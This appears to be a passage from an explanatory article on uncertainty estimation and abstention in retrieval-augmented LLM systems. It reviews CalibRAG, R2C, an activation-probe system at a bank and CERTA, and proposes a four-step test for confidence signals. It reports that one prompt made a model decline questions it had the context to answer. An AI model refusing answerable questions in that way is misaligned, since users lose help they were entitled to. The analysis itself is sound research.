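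CalibRAG's labels depend on both the document and the models that used it, so a developer would need to collect new labels after changing the model. The method also cannot directly check whether a document is true. A false passage on a new subject may look just like the helpful passages in its training data.

### Whether to search again

A low chance of a right answer isn't enough reason to search again, because a second search helps with only some questions. If no notice gives the 3D printer's hourly price, searching again won't find it. But if the first search for the card charge returned only the 2019 notice, adding "2026" to the query might well find the price list. A predictor could give both questions the same low chance of a right answer.

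Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent needs to estimate whether a different action now would change the outcome, not just how likely the whole run is to fail. In the earlier arithmetic, the first search for the card charge was worth 0.48 points. If it finds nothing useful and a second search has only a 20% chance of succeeding, the second search is worth 0.16 points, less than its cost of 0.2, so the system should abstain.

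Confidence in each step is a poor guide to whether the final result is right. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right. If errors occur independently, all ten steps are right in 35% of runs. If the errors all fall in the same runs, 90% of runs are entirely right. Each step's confidence could be perfectly calibrated in both cases.

Lin and colleagues measured four models' stated confidence over runs of up to 50 steps. That confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late.

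### Repeating the search with changes

Another way to estimate confidence is to disturb the agent's work and check whether it still reaches the same answer. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, call their version R2C. The agent first answers the question normally. The method then reruns part of the process several times, each time making one of three changes at random:

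- It rewords one of the search queries, which may bring up different documents.
- It prompts the model to treat what it has found so far as unhelpful and to write a new query.
- It has the model check whether its final answer fits the question and has support in the documents, and continue searching if not.

Confidence is the share of reruns that end in the original answer. If seven out of ten do, it is 0.7.

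R2C averaged an AUROC of 0.82 across five search agents and three datasets, compared with 0.77 for P(True) and 0.74 for ordinary repeated answers. Measures based on token probabilities did badly, with semantic entropy averaging 0.58 and several others at or below 0.5. Signals from inside the model therefore aren't always better than signals from its text, at least when the model answers after a long chain of searches and reasoning.

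Soudani and colleagues also used R2C to decide when to abstain, with a confidence threshold of 0.9. They counted a decision as correct if the agent gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one. R2C's decisions were correct 80.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the next best method. However, the agents' answers were right only 28% of the time on average, so always abstaining would have scored 72%. On Musique, the hardest dataset, R2C scored 87.4% and always abstaining would have scored 87.2%.

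R2C needed about three reruns to match what other methods achieved with ten, but each rerun can involve several searches. Like semantic entropy, R2C can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

### Reading activations before showing an answer

Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, describe a system at the bank Capital One that uses activations to decide whether to show an answer. The system helps customer-support staff search about 8,500 internal documents. Llama 3.1 8B writes an answer from the retrieved passages, then processes the question, passages and answer again. A small network takes the activations at each answer token in order and produces a confidence score. The network learned from answers graded by the bank's experts. If the score is too low, the system hides the answer.

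The score had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for a measure based on token probabilities and 0.63 for a version of the HHEM consistency model trained on the bank's data. At a threshold of 0.5, the system hid 29.9% of answers, and 95% of the answers it showed were right, up from 90%.

Out of 1,000 answers, about 900 would be right and 100 wrong. The system would hide roughly 240 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones, or four right answers for every wrong one. Under the scoring rule, this is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than 4 points, equivalent to an answering threshold of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.1 on the network's score, the system would hide about 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, which is worthwhile at a penalty of just over 2. The bank may well consider wrong advice harmful enough to justify the stricter setting, but it can't decide that from the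 gain in accuracy alone.

Huang and colleagues assume that retrieval is correct, and legal and subject experts at the bank vet its documents. The test therefore doesn't show how the signal would respond to an outdated or false passage. Each new model needs a new network, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the data are private.

### A relevance score labelled as certainty

CERTA, described earlier, uses much less computation and gives the model a cosine similarity as its "overall certainty". This led to more "I don't know" answers, which is an improvement only if the model abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

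Di Scala and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1 had relevant context, which they define as containing a full answer to the question, its confident answers fell from 22 to 12 out of 30. With incomplete context, they fell from 19 to 6. The second drop may be desirable, but the first suggests that the prompt also discouraged the model from answering when it had the information it needed. Only four of the 30 questions were factual with a definite answer, so the results can't show whether the remaining confident answers were more accurate.

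The scores also barely distinguished good context from bad. One version of CERTA averages the pairwise similarities between the question, context and answer. The average was 0.59 for a question about the meaning of life with a relevant passage, and 0.47 for a question about government surveillance with a passage about emotional intimacy. Taken literally, both scores indicate moderate uncertainty.

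Di Scala and colleagues conclude that a version with no score, which asks the model to be honest about its certainty, is "already sufficient". They didn't test false scores. A developer could test whether the number itself helps by giving the model the same questions and passages with the true score, a score from another random question, or a constant 0.5. If the true score helps the model choose which questions to answer, accuracy should be higher with it than with the other two at the same answer rate.

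A model that followed the true score perfectly would still be 96% certain of the library's outdated £2 charge. On current evidence, developers shouldn't present a similarity score to a model or a user as certainty. They could accurately label it "similarity between the question and the passage".

### A test for a proposed stand-in

A developer who wants to use a signal in place of a model's self-knowledge can test it on several hundred questions with known answers. The developer runs the system, grades each answer and records the signal for it. Any cutoffs are chosen using separate questions. The developer can then make four changes to this set-up to see what the signal responds to.

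1. **Swap the model.** Keep the questions and passages the same, but have a second model answer. Select the questions that only one of the models got right, and calculate the signal's AUROC for each model on those questions. A signal that is identical for both models will average exactly 0.5, because every success for one is a failure for the other. A retrieval score can't do better than this if the passages stay fixed. A signal that reflects each model's own knowledge should average clearly more.

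2. **Remove the answer from the collection.** Delete every passage that contains the answer and run the searches again. The model will now get some questions wrong and still answer others from memory. The signal should fall for the first group and stay high for the second. In the library example, deleting the 2026 price list would leave the top retrieval score at 0.96, because the 2019 notice already ranked first.

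3. **Insert a false passage.** Change only the answer in a good passage, for example from £5 to £2, and compare the signal before and after. A cosine similarity will hardly move, and a citation to the altered passage will still count as supported. A model with no memory of the charge may also stay confident. The developer should record how many answers from true passages the signal rejects as well, since a signal that distrusts every passage would catch all the false ones. If the signal fails, a stricter cutoff is unlikely to help, and the system needs other evidence such as document dates or a second source.

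4. **Compare it with an embedding-only baseline.** Train a simple classifier to predict the graded results from the embeddings of the question and passages, with no access to the answering model. Then add the proposed signal and measure how much the AUROC improves on new questions. A high AUROC on its own proves little, because an embedding of the question alone can do as well as a probe. If the signal adds nothing measurable to the baseline, the developer has no evidence that it carries information about the model beyond what the texts already reveal.
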